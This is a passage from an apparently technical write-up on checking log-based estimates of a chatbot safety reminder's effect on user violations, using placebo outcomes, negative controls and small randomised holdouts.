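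For the reminder, the placebo could be whether the same user's previous conversation ended in a violation, since a later reminder can't affect that. If the unlogged account flag raised the risk of a violation by the same amount in both conversations, the adjusted analysis would show the reminder increasing earlier violations by about 0.9 points instead of zero.

With 10,000 conversations from different users, though, that estimate would have a standard error of about 0.7, so the test would detect the problem less than a third of the time. With 100,000 conversations, it would almost always detect it. A placebo estimate near zero is therefore informative only if its interval is narrow enough to rule out a bias that matters.

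An outcome can't serve as a placebo test once it is among the controls, but the link study suggests that closely related past behaviour may be the most valuable control available. The analyst can control for violations in the previous few conversations and keep an earlier conversation for the test. If the trigger uses past violations, the analyst should control for all the ones it uses.

*Negative controls and how to use them* recommends listing the common causes of the treatment and the outcome before choosing a placebo outcome, and stating the expected direction of the bias in advance. The key assumption is that the same unmeasured confounders affect both the real outcome and the placebo outcome. Spelling mistakes in the user's first message would be a poor placebo outcome for the reminder, because they have little to do with whether the user wants something dangerous.

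Even a well-chosen placebo can mislead. *Negative controls* points out that measurement error or missing data can produce a non-zero result without any confounding, and that two opposite biases can cancel to give zero. In a safety log, adding a reminder might also send the conversation to human review, where staff find violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* discusses this problem in medicine. A placebo outcome can reveal uneven detection only if the same review process records it, and even then it can't easily distinguish uneven detection from confounding.

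### Calibration on a small randomised holdout

The most direct check is to repeat the Facebook comparisons on the developer's own system. A good design, based on the link experiment, is to let the trigger fire as usual, withhold the reminder at random in some of those conversations, and record that it would have appeared. This measures the effect on the conversations the reminder targets. If the developer withholds it in 1,000 of 5,000 such conversations, the standard error is about 1.2 points. The log-based analysis should estimate the effect for the same conversations, because otherwise the two estimates could differ even if neither is biased.

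A small holdout can detect only large biases. The earlier holdout of 1,000 conversations had a standard error of 1.7 points, which gives the difference between the experimental and log-based estimates a standard error of about 1.8. That difference would have to exceed 3.6 points to be significant, so agreement between the estimates would be weak evidence that the logs are reliable.

The analyst cannot correct the log-based estimate by subtracting the estimated bias, because this returns the experimental estimate, with all its uncertainty. If the experiment gives −4 and the logs give −1, the estimated bias is 3 points, and subtracting it from −1 gives −4 again.

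Calibration helps when the developer can apply what it learns to other cases. Suppose the developer has run nine similar safety measures with a small holdout each, and a tenth without one. If the bias is the same for all ten, averaging the nine estimates of it and using the average to correct the tenth measure's estimate gives a standard error of about 0.9 points, compared with 1.7 points from giving the tenth its own small holdout. But if the bias varies between measures with a standard deviation of 2 points, the corrected estimate's typical error rises to about 2.3 points, and the small holdout is better.

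The advertising results are a reason to expect such variation, since DML removed most of the bias in some campaigns and increased it in others. Gordon and colleagues suggest instead running experiments on a subset of campaigns and learning to predict the experimental results from easily collected measurements. They report that simple figures, such as purchases after a last click, can help predict an advert's true lift. A developer could try the same with safety measures, using replayed conversations or classifier scores as predictors, but would need many past experiments to learn from.

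A developer with only one experiment can combine it with the logs by weighting each, as in the pooling methods that Jin and Syrgkanis tested. This lowers the variance but introduces some of the logs' bias, so the interval has to allow for a plausible amount of bias. The sensitivity bound is one way to choose that amount. If unlogged confounding could plausibly shift the log-based estimate by 2.3 points, the logs add little to an experiment whose standard error is 1.2 points.
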